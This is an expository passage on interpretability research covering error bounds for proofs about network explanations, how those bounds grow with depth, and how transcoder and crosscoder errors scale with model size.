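Gross and colleagues had difficulty proving a useful guarantee even for a network with one layer. The calculation that determines where the network attends is a product of several matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates the product well. When they approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume in the proof that all the small errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless even though the actual error was small. In practice the errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why.

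Depth makes this much worse. In the proof method of *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the possible error $\varepsilon_l$ after layer $l$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \le K\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta,$$

where $K$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input and $\delta$ is the new error that the explanation adds. With $K = 3$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.40 after four and 295 after ten. The true error may stay tiny, but the proof can't show it.

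This method builds a proof from any crosscoder, so people would at least not have to write a new one for every network. So far it gives a useful guarantee for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model. Much of the error comes from entries that affect the same neuron together, so the researchers added a training penalty that favours one dominant entry at each neuron for each input. With the penalty, keeping only the dominant entries preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full set, compared with 10% without it. The penalty reduced reconstruction accuracy by a similar amount in language models across a thousandfold range of sizes.

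### The shortfall and the size of the network

The parts of larger networks don't seem to be less readable. Cammarata found readable neurons in image classifiers of every size he trained, and Ameisen and colleagues found richer concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in their 18-layer model. But a larger share of Haiku, the more capable model, was left unexplained. Its best transcoder had an error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model, despite having three times as many features. These errors are hard to compare exactly because nobody knows how many features each model needs.

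A larger dictionary reduces the error for a given network, up to a point, but it also gives people more parts to understand. Ameisen and colleagues also saw signs that the largest transcoders were slightly less faithful to how the original model works. The evidence therefore suggests that the total left to explain grows with network size, and that the unexplained share at best stays about the same.

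All of these measurements come from language models. Cammarata's series of classifiers would be good for repeating them. Researchers could replace each neuron in the largest network with predictions from its description, then find the smaller network in the series that classifies pictures as well as the altered one. If that network were only slightly smaller than the largest, the descriptions would be nearly complete.
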